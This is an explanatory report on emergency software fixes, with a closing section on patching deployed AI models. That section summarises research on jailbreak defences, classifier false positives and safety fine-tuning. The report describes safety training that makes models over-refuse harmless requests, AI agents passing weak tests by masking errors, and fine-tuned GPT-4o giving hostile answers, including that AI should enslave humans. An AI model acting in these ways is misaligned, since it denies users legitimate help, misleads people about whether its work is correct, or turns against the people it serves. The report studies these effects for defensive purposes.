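KBY Technologies argues that skipping the restart removes a chance to catch a bad patch. A restart probably wouldn't have caught this one, because the crash happened when a route expired, not when the server started. If the routes lasted an hour, a tester who installed the hotpatch and watched for ten minutes would have seen nothing wrong. KBY's advice to try the patch on one server for a day addresses this problem better.

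### Did each patch become less reliable?

More patches produce more failures even if their quality stays the same, so one bad month doesn't show that the failure rate per patch rose. Suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing a fault serious enough to need an emergency fix, independently of the others. A month with 100 patches would then have a 39% chance of at least one such fault, while a month with 974 would have a 99% chance and an average of nearly five.

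The available evidence fits this explanation but can't confirm it. Windows Central reports that Microsoft has released more out-of-band updates in 2026 than in previous years, but it gives no numbers. KBY Technologies, citing the technology news site The Register, reports that Windows Server 2025 needed one in each of September, October and November.

To find out whether patches became less reliable, a researcher would need the number of changes in each update and the number of regressions that users found within a fixed period, such as 30 days. The count would have to include changes unrelated to security, because the September update also contained improvements of that kind and one of them could have broken Remote Desktop. The researcher would also need to know whether AI wrote each faulty change. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix its flaws, but nothing published about the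 September and November faults indicates that AI wrote the faulty code.

### Why a wrong patch can pass every test

AI agents that write patches usually check their work by running the project's tests. As with human patches, if a test only repeats the reported crash, a patch can pass by hiding the error or blocking that one input.

An agent can also keep trying until a patch passes, which makes weak tests more dangerous on hard bugs. Suppose correct patches always pass and one in ten wrong patches passes by luck. If 40% of an agent's attempts at an easy bug are correct, about 87% of its passing patches will be correct. If only 5% of its attempts at a hard bug are correct, the share falls to about 34%, even though the tests are equally good. Emergency fixes often involve hard bugs and new, hastily written tests.

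Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked whether patches from three AI tools were correct. The patches were written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects that scores each patch by running tests. The benchmark had accepted 7.8% of the patches even though they failed tests written by the projects' developers. Of the patches that passed, 29.6% behaved differently from the original human patches. A manual check found that 28.6% of those, or about 8% of all passing patches, were certainly wrong. Together, these errors had inflated the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

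That looks similar to the roughly one-in-ten rate for human security patches, but the two can't be compared directly. The human figure includes failures that people noticed over months or years of use, while Wang and colleagues searched for errors immediately. They also treated the human patches as the correct answers, so they could not have detected human mistakes.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* that patches by Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as developers' patches. The model could not run the code and correct its mistakes as an agent can, so this result is weak evidence about today's tools.

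Systems built for security did better. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, after human researchers reviewed them. Neither number measures how often the patches fail over time, since a patch can pass a contest's checks or human review and still be incomplete.

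These results are also more than a year old. The best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models that understand flaws better should also repair them better, so the 2025 error rates are probably higher than those of current models. However, a model that is good at finding flaws may still overlook what its patch breaks.

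### Where the queue forms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude models, including Mythos, to search for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source projects. The totals below are from 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
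| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

People have yet to review most of the possible vulnerabilities that AI has found, and maintainers have yet to patch most of the ones they know about. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

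Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of every flaw it has reported or plans to report. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) notes that the ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

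The trend in patching looks different depending on which figure is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixed entries between early September and November, while Claude found almost 12,000 more possible flaws. But the broader count of patches rose from 421, the September figure in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), to 629, so patching was slow but had not stopped. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which KIberblick suggests helps explain its harsh tone.

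Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by 6 November. Of those, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The outside firms' 94% confirmation rate covers only the findings they reviewed.

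Exaggerated severity ratings can create false emergencies. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers who trust the AI's ratings may rush patches that could have gone through ordinary testing, while those who learn to distrust them may respond slowly to a real emergency.

These figures don't measure how good the patches are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched once a patch appears after the report, so an incomplete fix counts the same as a complete one.

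### How the same tools could prevent bad fixes

Many failed fixes leave a variant of the flaw open because nobody had time to look for it, and AI is well suited to that search. For example, Anthropic's list of flaws found by Claude includes one in Mastodon, a social network program. Attackers could use a special IPv6 address to get around its protection against a type of forged request, much like the invoice number "01042" in the web shop example. An AI that tries such alternatives before a patch goes out could catch the gap before attackers do.

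AI can also find flaws quickly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Searching only the code around one patch should take much less time. Developers can also ask an AI to write regression tests for the features a patch might affect, which would help with the shortage of tests in urgent fixes. CodeMender already has an AI reviewer that compares the old and new code to look for regressions.

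Some of this work could reduce the number of patches that developers need. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic had Claude look for ways to give attackers fewer routes into 25 open-source programs. Log4j's developers made a similar change when they switched JNDI off by default.

If the same AI model writes a patch, its tests and its review, it may misunderstand the cause of the flaw in the same way all three times. A team can reduce this risk by using a different model for the review, or by having a person write down what the patched program should do before the AI starts. Careful checking takes time but can help maintainers. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws, confirms each one before reporting it, and includes proof in the report. Projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports.

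Even with faster review, a patch still needs to be watched in use, but good tests can shorten the wait. In the Windows Server case, a test could have moved the server's clock forward until a route expired, exposing the crash in seconds. An AI could write that test in minutes if it or someone on the team thought to check expiring routes.

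## When is it worth rushing, and what makes a fast fix safer?

A fix protects only the machines that have it, so everyone who runs the software must decide how soon to install it. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of how system administrators discuss updates online, gives examples of the risks of waiting and of installing too soon. The WannaCry attackers used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, while a Microsoft patch in 2018 deleted files from people's home folders. Administrators who wait while others install a patch and report problems are less likely to be surprised by a bad patch but more likely to be attacked.

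### Weighing a bad patch against an attack

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this trade-off into a rule. An administrator should install a patch on the first day *t* when:

P(bad patch, *t*) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ P(break-in, *t*) × cost of a break-in

The first probability is the chance that the patch is faulty even though nobody has reported a problem by day *t*. The second is the chance that attackers break in if the administrator leaves the system unpatched.

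To estimate the first probability, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued no patch for 24 of them. Of the patches for the other 112, vendors later revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Warnings about these bad patches took a median of 17.5 days to appear, and one took 500 days. The second probability varies too much between organisations for a general estimate, so the researchers looked at when the bad patches came to light. The curve of these discoveries over time levelled off at around 10 days and again at around 30, and the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points.

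The sample included only 20 bad patches, and the researchers warned that the bends in the curve might be due to chance. A short wait would also leave much of the risk in place. At the median of 18 days, about ten of the bad patches would still have looked fine, along with the 92 good ones, so an administrator who had heard no complaints would have about a one-in-ten chance of installing a bad patch. The researchers added in a footnote that waiting would work much less well if everyone did it, since nobody would be left to discover the faults.

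Attackers have also become faster. In 2002, Beattie and colleagues cited research showing that attacks on a flaw peaked long after the patch came out. In October 2026, someone leaked two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to Kelley's *Speeding Up Patching* (2026), the leak came on 20 October, the patches came out the next day, and attack attempts began about 12 hours after the leak. Amazon had detected one attempt three days before the leak. None of the attempts after the leak ran code on a server, but an administrator who waited ten days to patch would have been relying on luck for the attacks to keep failing.

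Kelley thinks some of these attackers probably used AI, which reduces the time and skill needed to write an attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy similarly believes AI agents can work out an attack from public clues before a project announces its flaw. Google's Project Zero will shorten the time it gives vendors before publishing a flaw to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

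### How the best wait changes with the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose 10% of patches are bad, a bad patch costs a company $50,000, and a break-in costs $1 million. The chance that a bad patch is still undetected halves about every five days, and *h* is the daily chance of a successful attack. In thousands of dollars, the expected cost of waiting *t* days is:

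50 × 0.10 × e^(−t/7) + 1000 × *h* × *t*

Another day of waiting is worthwhile as long as the first term falls by more than the second rises. The two changes balance when *t* = 7 × ln(1 ÷ 1,400*h*). If *h* is 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000 a day, the best wait is about nine days. If *h* is above roughly 0.0007, the formula gives a negative number, so the company should patch at once.

| Situation | Patch at once | Wait 9 days | Wait 30 days |
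|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.0002 | $5,000 | $3,200 | $6,100 |
| *h* = 0.001 | $5,000 | $10,400 | $30,100 |
| *h* = 0.0002, and a rollback cuts the cost of a bad patch to $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,100 | $6,000 |

As the last row shows, a company that can undo a bad patch cheaply has less to gain from waiting for others to find the faults first. Cutting the cost of a bad patch from $50,000 to $20,000 shortens the best wait from nine days to two and a half, and at $14,000 or less there is no reason to wait.

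How quickly faults are found matters just as much. If half of the bad patches were still undetected after 17.5 days, as in Beattie and colleagues' sample, the 7 in the formula would become about 25. The company should then patch at once even at the lower risk of attack, because it would learn too little from each day of waiting to justify the exposure.

Patching when the two cost curves cross, as Beattie and colleagues recommended in 2002, generally doesn't minimise the total risk, although they say it does. The best time to patch depends on how fast each cost is changing, not on which one is larger. In the example with *h* = 0.001, the two costs are equal after about three days, when they total about $6,400, but patching at once would have cost $5,000.

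The risk of attack can jump within hours when someone publishes working attack code. Companies also differ in what they have to lose. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams built a later model for large organisations around the balance between confidentiality (keeping data from outsiders) and availability (keeping systems running). A hospital and a law firm could strike that balance differently, and so reasonably install the same patch on different dates.

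#### Choosing which updates to rush

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, collected records of 350 campaigns by 86 professional hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 and worked out which update policies would have protected five common Windows programs. The odds of a break-in were 4.9 times as high for a company that waited a month before each update as for one that updated immediately, and 9.1 times as high for one that waited three months.

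Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures don't mean that break-ins were 4.9 or 9.1 times as likely. If immediate updating left a 20% chance of a break-in, 4.9 times the odds would make it about 55%. Attackers who targeted a company that updated immediately could still have succeeded 14% to 33% of the time.

The most useful result is that a company could have made just 12% of the updates, installing only versions that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, without significantly changing its odds of being compromised. With far fewer updates to test, it could test each one more carefully. The share would probably be higher now, because AI has uncovered many more vulnerabilities for updates to fix.

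### Switches that developers test in advance

Developers can avoid part of the trade-off by preparing the emergency change in advance. Silvanovich describes how large vendors do this with feature flags. Developers can test the program with each flag on and off before they ship it, so switching a flag later doesn't send users untested code. The message that switches the flag is also tiny, so it reaches users much faster than a full update.

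Apple switched off Group FaceTime in January 2019, before it had a permanent fix for a bug that allowed eavesdropping. Kastrenakes reported in *Apple delays FaceTime bug fix until next week* that the software update came later than Apple had promised, but that nobody had been able to use the bug since the switch-off. Users went another week without group calls. If Apple had been unable to switch the feature off, it would have had to choose between releasing the fix early and leaving people open to eavesdropping.

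Turning off a flawed part of a program can be less disruptive when the program has a substitute for it. Phones and messaging apps often process incoming sound and video automatically, so a flaw in a codec (the code that compresses and decompresses media) may let an attacker in without the victim doing anything. Several vendors can disable at least some of these codecs remotely, and calls then use another one.

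#### Two versions in one program

Meta has gone further and put two versions of a whole library into the same program. Meta's *Escaping the Fork* (2026) explains how the company replaced its outdated private copy of WebRTC, a free library for voice and video calls. Billions of people used the old copy on many kinds of device, and a faulty replacement would have been hard to withdraw.

A program can't normally contain two versions of the same library, because thousands of functions have the same names in both. Meta's engineers wrote scripts that gave each version its own set of names, and added a thin layer of code that passes every request from the app to whichever version a setting selects. The engineers could then move some users to the new version, compare the results and move them back. This approach added about 5 megabytes to the program, compared with 38 if Meta had also duplicated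 the call-handling code above the library.

Meta tested the new version one app at a time, dealt with regressions and then deleted the old version. It reports that processor use fell by up to 10% and crash rates improved by up to 3%. These gains show that the new library was better, but they don't show how useful the switch was, because Meta doesn't say how often it had to move users back. The switch may not be instant, because each app chooses its version early in start-up and would probably have to restart if it were already running.

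In a security emergency, falling back to an old version of the same library gives imperfect protection, because that version often contains the same flaw or others that the new version has fixed. Meta's old copy also had known vulnerabilities. Silvanovich suggests including two different libraries that do the same job, such as two for the video format H.264. A flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other, so users could keep making video calls with the other library while the vendor repaired the flawed one. The vendor would have to test both, but could do so before any emergency.

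#### How many flaws a switch can cover

Most flaws are in code that no existing setting can turn off. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, looked for settings that would block known vulnerabilities in six programs and found them for only 25.2% of the vulnerabilities, ranging from 6.7% for the web software Squid to 54.8% for Internet Explorer. A setting can also turn off more than the flawed code. A flaw in the web server lighttpd affected one way of checking passwords, but the only setting that blocked it turned off every kind of login.

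The researchers therefore built Talos, a tool that adds a switch to individual functions in a program. When someone turns a function off, the program behaves as if that function had failed and runs its existing error-handling code. Talos blocked all 11 real vulnerabilities that the researchers tried to exploit. From tests of 320 switches, they estimated that it could block 75.1% of potential vulnerabilities. In 71.3% of those cases, users would lose about as much functionality as they would with an ordinary setting. Together, these figures imply that Talos could block about 54% of potential vulnerabilities with that level of loss, roughly twice the share covered by existing settings.

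That is good evidence that purpose-built switches can work on server programs, although nobody in the study used them during a real emergency. With this design, the program might also crash when it skips a function. A crash is usually better than data theft for a private database, but it might not be for an emergency phone line.

When software has no built-in off switch for a faulty feature, administrators have to improvise. After the PHP leak, *Security Through Binary Patching* (pancake, 2026) suggested rejecting the format in which web forms send files, or shutting the server down if its owner could tolerate the downtime. The post also shows how to edit the installed copy of PHP directly, without waiting for an official release. This is fast, but editing a live website's software by hand skips every test that the official patch went through.

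#### Switches that stop working

Prepared switches need upkeep. Knight Capital's reused marker and Cloudflare's killswitch both caused trouble in situations that nobody had tested.

Testing also becomes harder as switches accumulate. Twenty independent on-off switches have more than a million possible combinations, so testing each switch separately covers almost none of the combinations users might encounter. It helps to try out every emergency switch regularly and to delete those no longer needed, as Meta did with its old library.

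### Rolling back or repairing forward

When a change causes trouble, a team can roll it back or repair forward, which means leaving the change in place and adding another on top. A big advantage of rolling back is that nobody needs to understand the fault first. The team returns to a version that has already worked in ordinary use, while a forward repair is new code written under pressure.

Forward repairs often take several attempts. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues found detailed bug reports for 21 vulnerabilities in open-source programs, nine of which took two to six attempts to fix. For one flaw in the file server ProFTPD, the developer wrote five versions of the patch over 96 days, and one of the testers' last comments still reported a bug. Some of these attempts were drafts that users never received, so the figures don't give a failure rate for released patches, but they do suggest that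 a team shouldn't count on the first attempt being right.

A rollback is safe only under certain conditions:

- The old version must be free of the dangerous fault.
- Data and other systems must still work with it. Knight's incoming orders no longer did.
- The affected machines must be able to receive it. The computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed could not.

Security patches often fail the first condition. Rolling one back reopens the vulnerability, and by then attackers may have learned about it from the patch. For example, removing Microsoft's faulty update of September 2026 would also have removed the other fixes it contained.

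Even so, rolling back may be cheaper. In the earlier example, six days without a patch at the higher risk of attack would add about $6,000 to the expected cost, far less than the $50,000 cost of leaving a bad patch in place. Rolling back becomes the more expensive choice if attackers are already breaking into similar companies every day. A team that has to fix a bad patch with another change instead of rolling back can at least keep that change small and have someone other than its reviewer approve it, as Mozilla does for urgent Firefox patches.

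### What a staged rollout can detect

How much a staged rollout reveals depends mainly on how many people use the new version before the next stage. Suppose the first stage covers 10,000 sessions. A fault that affects one session in 1,000 should appear about ten times, and the chance of missing it is about one in 22,000. But a fault that affects one session in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing. If the full release then reaches ten million sessions a day, that fault will appear about 100 times daily. The vendor would need a first stage of about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

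A new fault can go unnoticed when some sessions already crash for other reasons. If one session in 100 does, the vendor expects 100 crashes in 10,000 sessions, and the number will commonly vary by ten or so in either direction. A fault that causes one extra crash per 1,000 sessions would add only ten, which would look like chance. Over 90,000 sessions, the same fault would add 90 crashes to the usual 900. That increase is about three times the normal variation and hard to overlook. A fault that produces a new kind of error message is much easier to spot, so good error reports can save a lot of waiting.

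The first users to receive a fix have to resemble the rest. Cloudflare's December outage affected only customers on its older software with certain firewall rules, so a first stage limited to servers with the newer software would not have revealed the problem. Timing matters too, as it did when Azure released an update over a quiet holiday weekend.

#### What the delay costs

A staged rollout leaves some people without the fix for longer, but the delay can be short. If a vendor sends a patch to 1% of machines at first, to 10% after an hour, and to everyone after seven hours, the average machine waits 6.4 hours. In the earlier example, at the higher risk of attack, this wait adds about $270 to the expected cost. If the early stages expose four out of five bad patches in time to spare the other 90% of machines, the expected cost of bad patches falls from $5,000 to $1,400.

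So a staged rollout can be worthwhile even when waiting nine days for other people's reports is not. With these numbers, skipping the stages would be worthwhile only if the daily chance of a successful attack were above about 1.4%, as it might be during a mass attack on that software. Cutting every stage to a tenth of its length would raise the threshold to about 14%, if the shorter stages caught as many faults. That supports Souppaya and Scarfone's advice to keep a trial of minutes or hours even in an emergency.

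Most of the delay comes in installing patches. Di Tizio and colleagues cite a finding that companies take more than 200 days to update 90% of their machines. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), a study of the healthcare sector, cites another finding that only 14% of patches reach machines on time. In the mathematical model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), writing patches instantly would barely reduce the share of systems that attackers can exploit, while installing them faster would reduce it considerably.

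A company in a hurry has better places to save time than the first hour of testing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations set a target time for installing critical patches on every affected machine and measure how far they fall short. They can then work out which checks prevent outages and which exist only out of habit.

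## How is a deployed AI model patched, and what can each kind of patch break?

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, its developer can often change the system around the model within minutes, while retraining the model usually takes days or longer. The table lists the main options, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates based on the work involved and assume that the developer has kept older versions and prepared the necessary switches.

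| Change | Rough time | What it alters | What a team can test first | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The instructions in every conversation that uses the prompt | Stored conversations, replayed with the new prompt | The model applies the instruction too broadly |
| Tighten a classifier | Minutes to hours | The score at which it blocks a request | False positives on recent traffic | More harmless requests fail |
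| Turn on fallback | Minutes to hours | Which model answers flagged requests | The weaker model's known performance | Worse answers to some harmless requests |
| Roll back | Minutes to hours | The whole model, or any part that changed | A great deal, because people have already used the old version | Old faults return and improvements disappear |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to carry out, often longer to decide | Whether anyone can use it | Whether dependent services have a substitute | Everyone loses the service |
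| Train a new classifier | Hours to days | What the safeguard recognises | Known attacks and recent traffic | False positives on related harmless topics |
| Edit stored facts or behaviours | Hours to days | Selected weights | The edited answer and any related ones the team thinks of | Related answers change, or contradict the edit |
| Train the model further | Days to weeks | Potentially all the weights | Samples of many behaviours | Over-refusal and shifts in unrelated behaviour |

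### Changes that leave the weights alone

Suppose a chatbot has accused a politician of a crime he didn't commit. The operator adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to discuss crimes by politicians. The false accusation becomes less likely, but the model may also refuse to summarise a real court verdict. Businesses that build products on the model usually write their own system prompts, so the new line may not reach their users.

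Extra instructions also seem to be a weak defence against people trying to get past them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares combinations of defences. Two that used no additional model, and so probably worked by adding text to the prompt, cut attack success by 18% and 31%. Combinations that included separate screening models cut it by 82% to 98%. All the combinations lowered the protected model's usefulness score, by about 7% to 14%, and the one that cut attack success by 31% lowered it nearly as much as the strongest combination did.

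Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user gets a worse answer instead of none. But a classifier has to flag the request first, so an attack that the classifier misses still reaches the stronger model. The weaker model also needs to resist the same attack, or be too limited for its answers to do much harm.

A rollback works best when a recent update caused the problem, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It is less useful against a newly discovered jailbreak, which may work on the previous version too.

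Withdrawing a model removes the fault completely only if the developer controls every copy. A developer that has published the weights can't recall them from people who downloaded them, or make those people install a new classifier. Withdrawal also pushes users towards other models, some of which may have fewer safeguards.

### What a stricter classifier costs

Developers often respond to a jailbreak by adding or tightening a classifier, and Anthropic added one after the 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5. Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

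Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The table compares two settings.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with a 0.1% false positive rate | 90 | 10 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches 99%, with a 1% false positive rate | 99 | 1 | About 10,000 | 1% |

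The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through does over 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That is probably true of requests for detailed help with a biological weapon, but clearly not of requests to write insults.

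The success rate per request understates the benefit against persistent attackers. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but a developer can also suspend an account after several flagged requests.

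Some users can face a much higher false positive rate than the average. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests are harmless chemistry questions, and these account for half of the 10,000 false positives at the stricter setting. A quarter of all harmless chemistry questions would then fail, while most other users would notice nothing.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the refusal rate can change between versions of a safety filter. The researchers, at Anthropic, wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had language models generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on those examples. Their prototype prioritized safety and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version covering the same subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) refused about 1.74%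 and also let fewer of the recorded attacks through. The people who had attacked the prototype had no chance to attack the improved version directly, so its safety advantage is less certain.

A narrower version, covering only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. As in the example above, the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

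Moving a classifier's threshold only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives so sharply because they also improved the classifier, mainly by describing many more kinds of harmless content and using more varied training examples. Those improvements take longer than changing a threshold. A team can get a new classifier sooner by giving an existing model written instructions, but the trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run than three versions of that approach.

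### Adapting a classifier to a new jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed learning quickly from each new jailbreak instead of trying to build a defence that withstands every one. Many researchers were attempting such a defence in 2024, and attackers publicly broke some of the best attempts within hours. The study tested five rapid-response defences on three models, including GPT-4o, using six known jailbreaking methods. Each defence drew on one or more successful examples of every method, plus 1,000 imitations per method, written by a language model and aimed at other harmful requests.

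Retraining an existing classifier on the imitations and on ordinary user prompts worked best. Given one example of each attack method, this approach reduced the success rate of the same methods by 99.6% and of unseen altered versions by 93.6%. Averaged across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the imitations and 1.3% with all of them.

Another defence used a language model to write text patterns to filter out the attacks. It worked well against the original attack methods but much worse against the altered ones, like a software patch that blocks only the reported input.

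All five defences increased refusals of harmless prompts. Retraining the classifier had the smallest effect, but the test conditions favoured it. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate and drew the harmless training prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. A company's users might send quite different requests.

The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, rather than having someone probe the updated classifier for gaps. Because the method can start only after someone has noticed a successful attack, Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to harms that require many exchanges with the model than to cases where a single answer could be disastrous.

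#### What has improved since

In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a fixed guard that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could revise the attack. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning from the attacks it encounters.

Defences can also become less effective without a determined opponent. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on one month of labelled data became less accurate over the next nine months as jailbreaks changed. Regularly retraining it on its own labels let it keep up without paying people to label every new batch. This worked because the changes were gradual. A sudden new kind of attack is harder to handle because a detector that doesn't recognise it will label the examples as harmless and then be retrained on those wrong labels.

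Classifiers have also improved. Peng and colleagues' classifier checked only the user's prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes newer Anthropic systems that judge the prompt and answer together while the model is writing the answer. The table compares these systems with Anthropic's earlier design. In the table, a serious hole is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

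| System | Serious holes found per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, whose first check reads the model's internal activity | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

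The final system clearly saves computing power, because its first check uses numbers the model already calculates and passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier that needs more computation. The gain in safety is less certain. Testers found one serious hole in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid testing programme also broke the third system in the table across all the test topics, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

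Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusals by running it on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, in which a classifier records what it would block without blocking it. An emergency team could do this for an hour. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of requests, 100,000 requests would produce about 50 flags, few enough for someone to read them all before the classifier goes live. A shadow run can't show which attacks the classifier misses.

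### Training that teaches a model to refuse too much

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, usually by fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of examples. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports how often harmless prompts, chosen because they resemble harmful ones, were refused before and after safety fine-tuning. Full refusals rose from 26.2% to 39.9% on 1,000 hard prompts from the OR-Bench test, and from 2.9% to 12.2% on 1,000 prompts from another test, MORBench. Ordinary conversations contain far fewer such prompts, so these figures don't predict how often everyday users would get a refusal.

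The paper's own safety method produced fewer full refusals on OR-Bench (30.1%), but another 9.7% of its answers were partial refusals. Its combined refusal rate was 39.8%, close to the fine-tuned model's 40.9%. A partial refusal may still help the user, so the same patch could look good or bad depending on whether a developer reports only full refusals or only the combined rate.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Safety training increased the share of attacks that two models resisted to more than 90%, but the models also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. This happens because training a model to refuse one toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse every prompt that it represents in a similar way, including harmless ones.

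The researchers also followed three example prompts through the training of a small model. In the early and middle phases, the probability that the model would refuse an entirely normal prompt reached about 10%. One prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that a hurried team that stops training too soon might leave the model worse for ordinary users than if it had finished.

The choice of training examples affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to words that appear often in harmful examples but also have innocent uses, such as "drop" and "execute", which are everyday terms in database work. Adding general harmless examples still left strong over-refusal, but adding harmless examples that contained the trigger words reduced it considerably, even when there were far fewer of them.

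The form of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests than the others, with either 256 or 2,048 training examples. A team in a hurry could apply both findings with little effort by having a language model write a harmless counterpart to every harmful example and explain why each harmful request is dangerous.

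### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can have stranger effects than over-refusal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The same fine-tuning on the newer GPT-4.1 produced a rate of about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

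They then varied the training to find what caused it. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the intention that the examples imply, as well as their content. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly hostile.

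An emergency safety update normally trains a model on good answers, so these experiments are weak evidence that such an update would make it malicious. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment.

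The greater danger for a hurried team is missing bad training examples, since nobody can read thousands of answers collected in an afternoon. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increases broad misalignment. Errors scattered through a mixed dataset may therefore do more harm than the same number on one topic.

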